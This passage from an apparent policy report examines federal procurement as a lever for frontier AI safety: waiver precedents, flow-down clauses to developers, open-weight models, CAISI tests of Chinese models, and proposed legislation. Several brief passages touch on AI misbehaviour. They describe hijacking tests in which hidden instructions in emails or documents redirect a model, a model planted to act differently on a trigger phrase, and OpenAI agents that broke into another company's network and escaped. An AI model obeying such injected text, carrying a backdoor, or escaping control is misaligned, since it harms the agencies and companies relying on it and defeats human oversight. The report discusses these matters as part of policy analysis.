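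The Director of National Intelligence can also grant waivers and needs to find only that a waiver serves national security. This power has no end date and requires no phase-out plan. Even so, in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States* (Silfen, 2025), the government could identify only two such waivers, and possibly a third for the State Department. There is no reliable count of the waivers that agency heads granted.

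One of the two known waivers went to the Defense Department. It began in August 2020 as a delay of about seven weeks. Ellen Lord, the department's acquisition chief, said it covered a narrow set of low-risk commodities and the department was not seeking more waivers at that time, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020). Inside Cybersecurity's *Pentagon grants contractors two-year extension on Huawei ban* (2020) then reported that the waiver had been extended by two years. The public learned of the original waiver from the press, and AGC's *Impact on Construction Unclear* (2020) described the extension from a recently declassified memo. The waiver expired in September 2022. In July 2024, Fortune reported that the department still could not avoid every company that relied on Huawei and was seeking another waiver, which led to a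 new dispute with Congress.

The other waiver went to USAID, the foreign aid agency, for work in countries where no telecommunications provider complied with the ban. Its end date moved from 2020 to 2022 and then to 2028. One USAID contractor, Q2 Impact, used the waiver in Egypt. GSA disqualified the company from a large government-wide contract because it admitted using banned equipment. Judge Silfen ruled that GSA had misread the law, because the company used the equipment only for the USAID contract covered by the waiver. But the judge added that an agency with sensitive work can state in its solicitation that it won't accept contractors that rely on a waiver.

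Section 889 also has general exceptions, such as one for equipment that cannot route or read users' data. GSA used a deviation to add another, dropping the declarations that bidders on some low- and medium-risk orders had to make under the first part of the ban. Enforcement of the second part relied on companies' own statements from the start. A company can declare that it uses no banned equipment after a "reasonable inquiry" into its own records, with no audit required.

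### Buy American waivers

The Buy American Act of 1933 and related laws generally require agencies to buy American-made goods. Agencies can waive them if, for example, nobody makes the product in the United States or the American version costs unreasonably more. In fiscal 2017, agencies spent $196 billion on products, including about $7.8 billion, or 4%, on foreign goods, according to a summary of GAO's figures by the trade blog Djaghe. Waivers under trade agreements accounted for $550 million of the spending on foreign goods.

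The true total may be higher. GAO found that agencies had recorded the waiver or exception incorrectly in six of the 38 contracts it reviewed, and that the federal contracts database could not fully capture these details. The figures also measure spending, not the number of waivers officials granted.

In 2021, President Biden set up a Made in America Office within OMB to review proposed waivers. Inside Government Contracts' *The Made in America Office Website Is Live* (2021) described the office's new website as the first central database of these proposals, with a justification for each. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2023) found that agencies still could not report all their waivers there and that users had trouble navigating the site. GAO recommended setting a date by which agencies could report waivers based on unreasonable cost, but OMB did not respond, according to Grier's *Buy American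 Waiver Website Criticized* (2024). Anyone can now download the listings by type, but there is still no reliable government-wide total.

Competitors can sometimes challenge a waiver. Mondaq's *Float Like a Butterfly Valve, Sting Like a BAA Requirement* describes a rare August 2023 decision in which GAO upheld a company's protest against a waiver by the Army Corps of Engineers.

### The software security form

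In 2022, OMB told agencies to obtain a signed form from software producers before using certain products. The producer had to attest that it followed secure development practices, which the government had drawn from a federal standard after a 2021 executive order. OMB first set deadlines in 2023, then postponed them until the form was ready. The process took effect across government only in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

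The requirement lasted less than two years. On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the 2022 memorandum and its 2023 update. OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form or require a list of a product's software components, but they no longer have to. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the FAR, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes, so OMB could end the requirement with a short memorandum.

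In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, the head of the software industry group SAFECode, disputed part of OMB's reasoning. Lipner wrote that the group had not found the form especially burdensome, because almost any company with a mature security programme would already meet the underlying standard. The group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of that standard's practices. Smaller suppliers may have found the form harder, but OMB's memorandum includes no cost figures.

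### Safeguards for high-impact AI

The federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counted 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses of AI that agencies had reported by 16 December 2024, two weeks after the deadline for OMB's 2024 safeguards. Of these, 206 (91%) had extensions of up to a year. OMB considered why each agency had missed the deadline, how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services. The percentage is provisional because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory.

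Under OMB's 2025 memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must recertify each waiver every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to publish a summary of each waiver. If the AI use is too sensitive to list publicly, the agency must still publish the number of waived safeguards. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

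Agencies had barely used their waiver power by the April deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and described one active waiver, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Energy Department had not classified the tool as high-impact.

Some agencies relabelled their systems instead. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of the "deployed" category, which exempted them from the requirements. Brookings found that agencies downgraded 32 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and upgraded eight. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses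 high-impact, while Veterans Affairs reported 215.

Agencies can relabel a system without trying to evade the rules. The 2025 definition is narrower than the 2024 one, and more than half of the 32 downgrades rested on a finding that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes that are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted safeguard information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot", a category that can be exempt.

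OMB's rules make it easier for an agency to relabel a use as not high-impact than to get a waiver. A lower-ranking official can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and nobody has to renew it each year. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary of these decisions too, but the Customs and Border Protection case suggests that some don't.

Other agencies kept deployed systems in use without showing that they had the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information. Some agencies have since added missing information, including Veterans Affairs for its 90 deployed uses. The rule had some effect, since the Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet its requirements.

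The table compares the precedents.

| Restriction | Grounds for relief | Who decides | Publicity | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, agency waiver | Compelling need for more time | Agency head, until August 2022 | Notice to Congress | No reliable count |
| Section 889, intelligence waiver | National security interest | Director of National Intelligence | None required by the statute | Two, possibly three, by early 2025 |
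| Buy American laws | Product unavailable, cost unreasonable and others | Agency, with OMB review since 2021 | Public website, incomplete in 2023 | No reliable count |
| Software security form | Burden and poor fit with agencies' risks | OMB | Published memorandum | Requirement withdrawn for all agencies |
| AI safeguards, 2024 extensions | More time needed; risk of interrupting services | OMB | Published total | 206 of 227 uses |
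| AI safeguards, 2025 waivers | Greater overall risk or an unacceptable obstacle | Agency's chief AI officer | Public summaries | Very few found; no complete count |

### Where pressure for AI waivers would be greatest

Agencies will probably push hardest for a waiver when one model is clearly ahead, the need is urgent and switching would be slow. USAID's waiver lasted so long because its contractors in Egypt had no compliant network to use. Agencies that have a choice can avoid needing a waiver. The officials who wrote the section 889 rule expected a waiver to take at least a few weeks, and said an agency in a hurry could reasonably choose a bidder that didn't need one.

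The agency buying the $20 million assistant would have little reason to seek a waiver for an untested model, because several models can draft letters. A team defending a government network might have a much stronger case if only the newest model could find the flaw that attackers were using. The National Security Agency's reliance on Claude Mythos, which the waiver in Memorandum 11 could protect, fits this pattern, but it is only one example.

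The comparison with Huawei equipment may overstate the problem. An agency can replace a model more easily than a country can replace its telephone network, and a rival may catch up within months. An AI waiver could therefore be much shorter than USAID's. But the government buys from only a few leading developers, so a single waiver could cover a large share of its AI use. The high-impact AI inventories also suggest that agencies may avoid asking for waivers by calling a purchase a pilot or deciding that a model does not meet the definition of "frontier".

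### Which limits on waivers have worked

Supporters of waivers argue that without them, legislators will not pass a strict rule or officials will abandon it in the first emergency. Section 889 partly supports this, since USAID could keep working where it had no alternative while the ban stayed in force for most other contractors. OMB's 2024 extensions also spared agencies from having to switch off nearly all their rights- and safety-impacting AI at once, and most of the safeguards survived the change of administration. But a rule that excuses nine out of ten systems protects few people until the extensions end, and the Pentagon's 2024 request showed that extra time doesn't guarantee compliance.

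Expiry dates have worked best when the official who granted the waiver could not extend them. Congress ended agency heads' power to waive section 889 in August 2022. The two known intelligence waivers also had end dates, but these were extended by years. An AI waiver could last 90 days and be renewed once, with any further extension requiring approval from outside the agency.

Requiring senior sign-off may have helped keep waivers rare. The U.S. Navy's *5204.2104 Waivers*, for example, allowed only an assistant secretary to approve waivers under section 889, and the assistant secretary could not delegate that power. For high-impact AI, though, senior officials had to approve waivers but not decisions to relabel a system as not high-impact. Under an AI testing condition, the same senior official should have to approve any waiver, pilot exemption or decision that a model is not covered.

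Public notice is most useful when somebody can act on it, as the company that protested the Army Corps of Engineers' waiver did. A notice for an AI waiver should give the model, the reason and the end date. It should appear before the agency signs the contract, so that a developer whose model has been tested can object. For classified purchases, agencies could publish totals, as OMB's rule provides for sensitive uses.

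There is less evidence on fallback plans. Section 889 required a phase-out plan for waivers granted by agency heads, but without a count of those waivers or their results, nobody can tell whether the plans worked. The law required no plan for the intelligence director's waivers, and the Defense Department still could not fully comply almost two years after its waiver from the director expired. For AI, the plan could name a second, already tested model and set a date for switching to it.

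Reports to Congress can make waivers politically harder to grant, and lawmakers did resist the Pentagon's 2024 request. But under section 889, agency heads could report up to 30 days after granting a waiver, when the contract might already be signed. Requiring the report beforehand, except in an emergency, would give committees time to object.

None of these limits would have kept the software form in place, because OMB withdrew the whole requirement. Unlike the Huawei ban, that requirement was not set by statute.

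## Do the conditions reach developers with no federal contract?

The conditions often do not reach these developers, because a contract generally binds only the companies that sign it, and a frontier developer may have no contract with the agency that uses its model. An agency can extend a condition to the developer through the contracts that connect them, or it can limit which models anyone may sell it. Open-weight models are harder to cover because an agency can download one without dealing with a seller.

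### From the agency to the developer

Suppose the $20 million assistant reaches the agency through three contracts. The agency buys it from the reseller, the reseller pays a cloud platform for access to the model, and the platform licenses the model from the developer. If the developer skips a safety test, the agency generally has a claim only against the reseller, and only if the reseller promised that the test would be done. The reseller would then have to recover its losses from the platform, and the platform from the developer.

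A flow-down clause requires the reseller to put the same duty into its contract with the platform, and requires the platform to put it into its contract with the developer. Each company still reports to its own customer, so reports reach the agency slowly. If every contract allows 72 hours to report an incident, and each company uses all of it, the agency learns of the incident nine days after the developer does.

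The reseller also has to persuade the other companies to sign. A developer with billions in sales could consider a $20 million order trivial, even if the order is vital to the reseller. If the developer offers only its standard terms, the reseller must find another model or give up the bid.

Even with a signature, the reseller can prove only part of what the agency wants to know. It can show its contracts, its settings, where it sends the agency's data, which version of the model it requested and how that version did in the reseller's own tests, but not that the developer properly tested whether the model could help with bioweapons, or that nobody has stolen the weights. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, told GSA that contractors can't audit a third party's training decisions. GSA's clause lets a contractor rely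 partly on its subcontractors' attestations, but the agency then has to trust the company that signed the attestation instead of the reseller.

Companies disagree about who should carry the duties. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, whose platforms run other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected to placing duties on a publisher that never receives government data. Each complaint is reasonable by itself, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been responsible for an openly published model that a platform provider hosts for an agency.

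### Three ways to reach the developer

The Energy Department's clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every tier. A safety clause with the same reach would cover the developer behind the assistant if the developer counts as a subcontractor. The developer might argue that it doesn't, because it sold the platform a standard product and did no work on the federal contract.

GSA's June draft tried to settle that question by naming the roles it covered. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes four flow-down clauses, one each for developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. It warns that the duties could reach companies that had never considered themselves government contractors. Nvidia objected that a publisher of open models could not fulfil the flow-down terms, and that the rule would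 therefore exclude its models from federal work.

GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the terms now flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. But GSA counts a supplier as a subcontractor only if the supplier itself processes, transmits or handles that data. This largely follows Nvidia's principle that duties should follow the data.

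The principle makes sense for a clause about protecting data, since a company that never receives the agency's case files can't leak them, but it works badly for frontier safety. If the cloud platform runs the assistant's model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's prompts, the platform has duties under the clause and the developer has none. The more carefully the platform keeps government data from the developer, the less the clause applies to the developer. Yet the developer's testing matters most, and only the developer knows what its unpublished tests found, whether someone has copied the weights, or whether it weakened the model's safeguards in the latest version.

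A third design would let agencies buy only from a list of cleared models, whoever sells them. CAISI, for example, could list each version it has examined. A reseller would check the list instead of negotiating with the developer, and one examination would serve every agency, much as one FedRAMP authorisation does for a cloud service.

| Design | When it binds the developer | What the agency can check | Main weakness |
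|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-down to every tier | When every company in the chain signs the term | Contracts and signed statements | One refusal breaks the chain |
| Flow-down only with government data | When the developer handles the agency's data | Contracts and signed statements from companies that handle data | Misses a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers |
| Cleared list | Only if the developer signs an agreement to get its model listed | Whether the exact version is on the list | An entry covers one version and can become outdated |

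A list alone would not make a developer report incidents or follow its safety framework. CAISI could address this by asking developers of closed models to sign an agreement before it listed their models. The developer would promise CAISI directly to report incidents, give notice of changes and keep the listed version available. If the developer broke the agreement, CAISI could remove the model from the list, and no reseller could then sell it to agencies. That is a heavy penalty, so the developer should get notice and a chance to respond first.

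Agencies could use the list for testing and GSA's approach for data, but a government-wide list would raise the same legal questions as any other testing condition.

### When nobody sells the model

The agency could instead build its assistant on an open-weight model. If its own staff downloaded the weights for free and ran them on the agency's computers, there would be no purchase to attach a condition to and no seller to certify compliance. More likely, the agency would hire an integrator, a company that installs the model and connects it to the case files. The integrator could vouch for its own installation, but not for how the developer trained the model.

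The developer of a closed model can replace a faulty version for all its customers at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people install it. Even if the agency deletes its own copy, nobody can recall the others. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

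A purchasing condition can do little about that risk once the weights are public, because the weights stay online even if every agency refuses to use them. The condition could have more effect before publication. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published a first assessment on 23 July. In August, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

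Both cases show that a developer can leave time for testing between finishing a model and publishing its weights. An American company that wants federal agencies to use its open model might give CAISI that time in return for a place on the list. A Chinese company with no prospect of federal business doesn't have that reason to cooperate.

### What GSA means by "open"

GSA's clause distinguishes three kinds of openness, a distinction that matters mainly for its terms on foreign control. GSA has loosened those terms since March. Pullin and colleagues note that the first draft banned every foreign AI component, including open-source ones. Under the June draft, contractors had to "maximize" their use of models from companies that are incorporated in the United States and that no foreign government can compel to hand over government data.

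| Term | What the publisher makes public | Must the contractor pass on the foreign-control terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code and the data for training, validation and testing | No |
| Open-weight model | Weights, but not the matching training code and data | Yes, no exception |
| Open component | Source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it | No |

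A contractor that uses a fully open model therefore does not have to pass on terms about who made it or which country's law governs its maker. Apparently, the model's origin matters less because outsiders can examine everything that went into it. But the exception covers only what the contractor passes on. The main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause, according to Will.

The exception does not cover open-weight models, but a publisher that handles no government data is not a subcontractor under the clause anyway. The lack of an exception probably matters most to a company that hosts an open-weight model for the contractor, since that company handles government data.

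None of these definitions measures how dangerous a model is. Someone can remove the safeguards from a fully open model at least as easily as from an open-weight one, and a model with published training data can still help with a cyberattack.

### What CAISI found in Chinese open models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models show how the government can examine a model without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier.

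The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. The testers switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it to build exploits in 10 ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

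The hijacking test, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, may be the most relevant one for an assistant that reads case files. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

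Z.ai had published no results on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, so an agency that relied on the developer's documents would have learned nothing about them. Developers can also choose tests on which their models do well. In CAISI's comparison with leading American models, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked roughly equal on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported but fell behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance. CAISI put the overall gap at eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

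Kimi K3 came closer to the American models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to break into.

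GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the same assessment, slightly above the 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. A purchasing rule with a limit of 23% would have accepted the model at 21.4% and rejected it at 24%. An agency would need to allow for such variation before excluding a bidder over a few points.

### The House chairs' proposed ban

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed banning Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, whatever their test results. The ban is one of 12 recommendations in the report on their seven-month investigation, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The investigation found that American companies were increasingly adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive (House Homeland Security Committee,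 2026). In July, Senator Tom Cotton had called for a similar ban covering agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

The chairs argue partly from experience with Huawei. Congress warned about the company's equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to find than equipment, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product.

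For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot. A federal contractor whose engineers used Composer 2 might never learn that a ban covered the model. The chairs also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. This would help honest suppliers comply, but each supplier would still depend on what its own suppliers disclosed. If the ban covered every tool that contractors use for federal work, it would go much further than GSA's clause, which exempts most internal tools.

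The main argument for a ban is that tests may miss a danger the developer planted deliberately. A model could behave well in CAISI's tests but badly when an agency's files contained a particular phrase. The chairs warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in Chinese models' behaviour and security, and Cotton wrote that auditing "produces limited assurances". Tests could also miss a danger planted in an American model, but an American developer has less reason to help a foreign government and faces American courts if it does.

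A ban based on origin would still be a poor substitute for a safety condition. It would exclude a Chinese model that an agency had tested thoroughly and ran on an isolated network, but admit an American model that nobody outside the company had tested. It also could not reduce the threat from attackers who use these models. According to the chairs, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

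In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. For federal contracts, a policy between these two might exclude the models from sensitive systems but allow tested copies in work such as research, where the agency controls the computer and the data is already public.

### Who tests what, and after which changes

White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks for now, as Will notes. An agency that accepted only reviewed models would therefore exclude every open model without testing any of them. CAISI could test open models itself, since it can download public weights without permission.

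The contract would have to identify the exact file that CAISI examined. The integrator could record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to use that copy for its own customers. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's service or other hosting companies might give different results, especially on safeguards. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

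The listed version would therefore need to include the file, the level of compression and the main settings. If the integrator used another setup, it could rerun a sample of CAISI's tests to see whether the results still held.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on specialised material, creates a new version with a new fingerprint. Suppose the integrator fine-tunes an open model on 50,000 of the agency's old letters. The original tests still indicate the model's dangerous abilities fairly well, because letters about benefits are unlikely to teach it to build weapons. But further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, so the tests are a poor guide to its safeguards.

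CAISI should test the original model both as published and with its safeguards removed. It did not test GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, and said its safeguard results therefore measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. The integrator should then test each fine-tuned version for refusals, hijacking and accuracy, and give the results to the agency. For example, if the original model refused 190 of 200 harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refused only 140, the integrator would have to retrain that version or add a separate filter. If the integrator had fine-tuned the model on cyberattack data, CAISI would need to test the model's abilities again.

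This division would save much of the government's testing capacity. If 10 agencies fine-tuned the same model and each version needed a 30-day government test, CAISI would have to do 300 days of testing. If CAISI instead tested the original model once for 30 days and an integrator ran a five-day check on each version, testing would take 80 days in total, and CAISI would do 30 of them.

### Would strict conditions shut out open models?

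A clause that requires the developer's signature would exclude many open models, even if they did well in every test. Their publishers earn nothing when an agency downloads them and have little reason to accept legal duties. The vendor of a closed model is paid for each sale and can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many customers. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that its members lack the money to build models from scratch, so rules that exclude open-weight models would also exclude small companies that adapt them for specialised work.

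More than 230 companies, including Google and OpenAI, defended open models in a July 2026 letter. They argued that customers can inspect and modify these models and avoid dependence on one provider, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Inspection is limited because reading the billions of numbers that make up a model does not reveal what it will do. But testers can run an open model on their own computers as often as they like without its developer seeing the questions, which is useful for tests that the government wants to keep secret.

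An agency that runs its own copy of an open model can also keep working through a sudden loss of service, such as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026. The savings are less certain, since the agency has to pay for computers and staff. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.

Agencies would have more choice if American companies published stronger open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Agencies could also help by accepting equivalent evidence, such as a CAISI test of the public weights instead of a developer's promise of access, and the integrator's monitoring instead of the developer's incident reports.

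Closed vendors have some safety advantages because they can watch for misuse across all their customers, fix a weakness for everyone and cut off an attacker. An agency can give credit for monitoring and fast fixes, but it should name those abilities in the solicitation rather than ask for a closed model. An integrator that provides them for an open model can then earn the same credit.

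## Is procurement a good substitute for direct regulation?

Procurement is a poor substitute for a law, because a developer can give up its federal contracts and keep building the same models. Its main advantage is that agencies can use it now, while Congress has discussed several plans for regulating frontier developers but passed none. But an administration can use its buying power to demand weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did and GSA proposed to do in early 2026.

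### What Congress could do instead

The most detailed plan is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, whose requirements for frameworks, audits and incident reports increase with a developer's size. The bill has five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It comes from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to the Washington Examiner.

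That draft would have made developers liable for up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July.

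Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with a stronger sanction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters account of the talks, reports that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

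A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in an emergency, such as a loss of control. The maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

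*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes the broadest plan. It calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training runs, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

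The administration has so far relied on promises. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

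Congress has been slow even with less ambitious bills. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The same deadline applies to Obernolte's separate bill to write CAISI into law, which the House Science Committee advanced in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

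### How the two routes compare

| | Contract conditions | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that sell to agencies, and suppliers that accept the terms | Every developer the statute defines, whatever it sells |
| Speed | Weeks or months | Often years |
| Durability | An agency or a new president can withdraw them | Repeal takes another act of Congress |
| Sanctions | Lost sales and exclusion, plus damages for fraud | Fines, blocked releases or shutdown orders, depending on the bill |
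| Public accountability | Public comment on some general clauses, little on negotiated deals | Published text and recorded votes |
| Models used only inside the developer | Hard to justify legally, because no agency has bought them | Congress can cover them directly, as the June House draft did |

The agent responsible for OpenAI's July break-in ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released, so no federal agency had a contract for it. Agencies could have stopped buying other OpenAI products, but that would not have shut down the escaped model. With direct regulation under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security could have ordered a shutdown if the rules written under the bill covered that model and that kind of incident.

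The penalties also differ in size. A developer that ignored a shutdown order for ten days could owe $200 million. Losing the hypothetical $20 million assistant contract would reduce its sales by at most $20 million, and probably by much less, because the reseller and the cloud platform take their shares first.

The government can act faster through contracts than through direct regulation, as GSA's clauses on AI and diversity programmes showed. But it has other fast tools, including the export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026.

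### How much federal business is worth to a developer

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). If the Pentagon had ordered the maximum, Anthropic would have received an average of $100 million a year. The table compares that amount with three levels of revenue.

| Developer's annual revenue | Share that $100 million represents |
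|---|---|
| $500 million, the threshold for large developers in the June House draft | 20% |
| $5 billion, a threshold for the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties | 2% |
| $400 billion, roughly what Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2025 | 0.025% |

A small developer's survival could depend on meeting a procurement condition, but losing federal contracts would barely affect Google's revenue. Even ten times its current federal business would be only 0.25% of Alphabet's revenue.

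The ratio leaves out much of what makes the government a valuable customer. Some federal sales go through other contractors, as when Claude reached classified networks through a Palantir system. Revenue is also a poor measure of use when developers charge agencies a dollar or less. A developer that loses federal work may lose the prestige that helps it sell to banks and hospitals, as well as access to classified networks that a rival could take years to win. But a contract ceiling is only the most an agency may order, so the real income may be far below $100 million a year.

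Anthropic's experience suggests that a leading developer can survive without some federal business. The Pentagon excluded the company in March 2026. By September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). This isn't a clean test, because a court had blocked part of the government's action. Anthropic also fought the rest in a long legal battle, perhaps because of the damage to its reputation.

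Some developers have no federal sales to lose. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have little prospect of selling to American agencies, although an American law would also be hard to enforce against them. Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory, announced when it was founded in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A contract condition can't influence a company with that plan, and a statute that covers only developers with $500 million in revenue would miss it too. Americans for Responsible Innovation would avoid this gap by also basing coverage on what a developer spends on computing power for training.

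### The case for starting with contracts

Supporters of procurement can point out that the government already has the power to impose some conditions, such as testing a model it plans to use. Even critics of GSA's clause accept using purchasing for policy goals. *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the practice "time-honored and often appropriate".

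Parts of the government are also expert buyers. The National Security Agency and CAISI can examine a frontier model in ways that most customers cannot, and the Pentagon tests models before it deploys them. But most agencies lack these skills. The Brennan Center cites the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who found that agencies usually know nothing about how the automated systems they buy were designed.

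Albert Sanchez-Graells, a British scholar of procurement law, thinks this weakness is built into the buyer's role. In a 2024 article, which Orla Lynskey reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell, he argues that a purchasing team is badly placed to police the department that wants the AI, because it works for that department. And when official guidance offers only broad principles such as "safety", the team has to rely on the seller or on industry standards to turn them into technical requirements, so the company ends up writing the rule it should follow. He proposes an independent regulator for the public sector's use of AI. His evidence comes mainly from the United Kingdom, but an American contracting officer who had to judge a safety framework without a CAISI standard would face the same problem.

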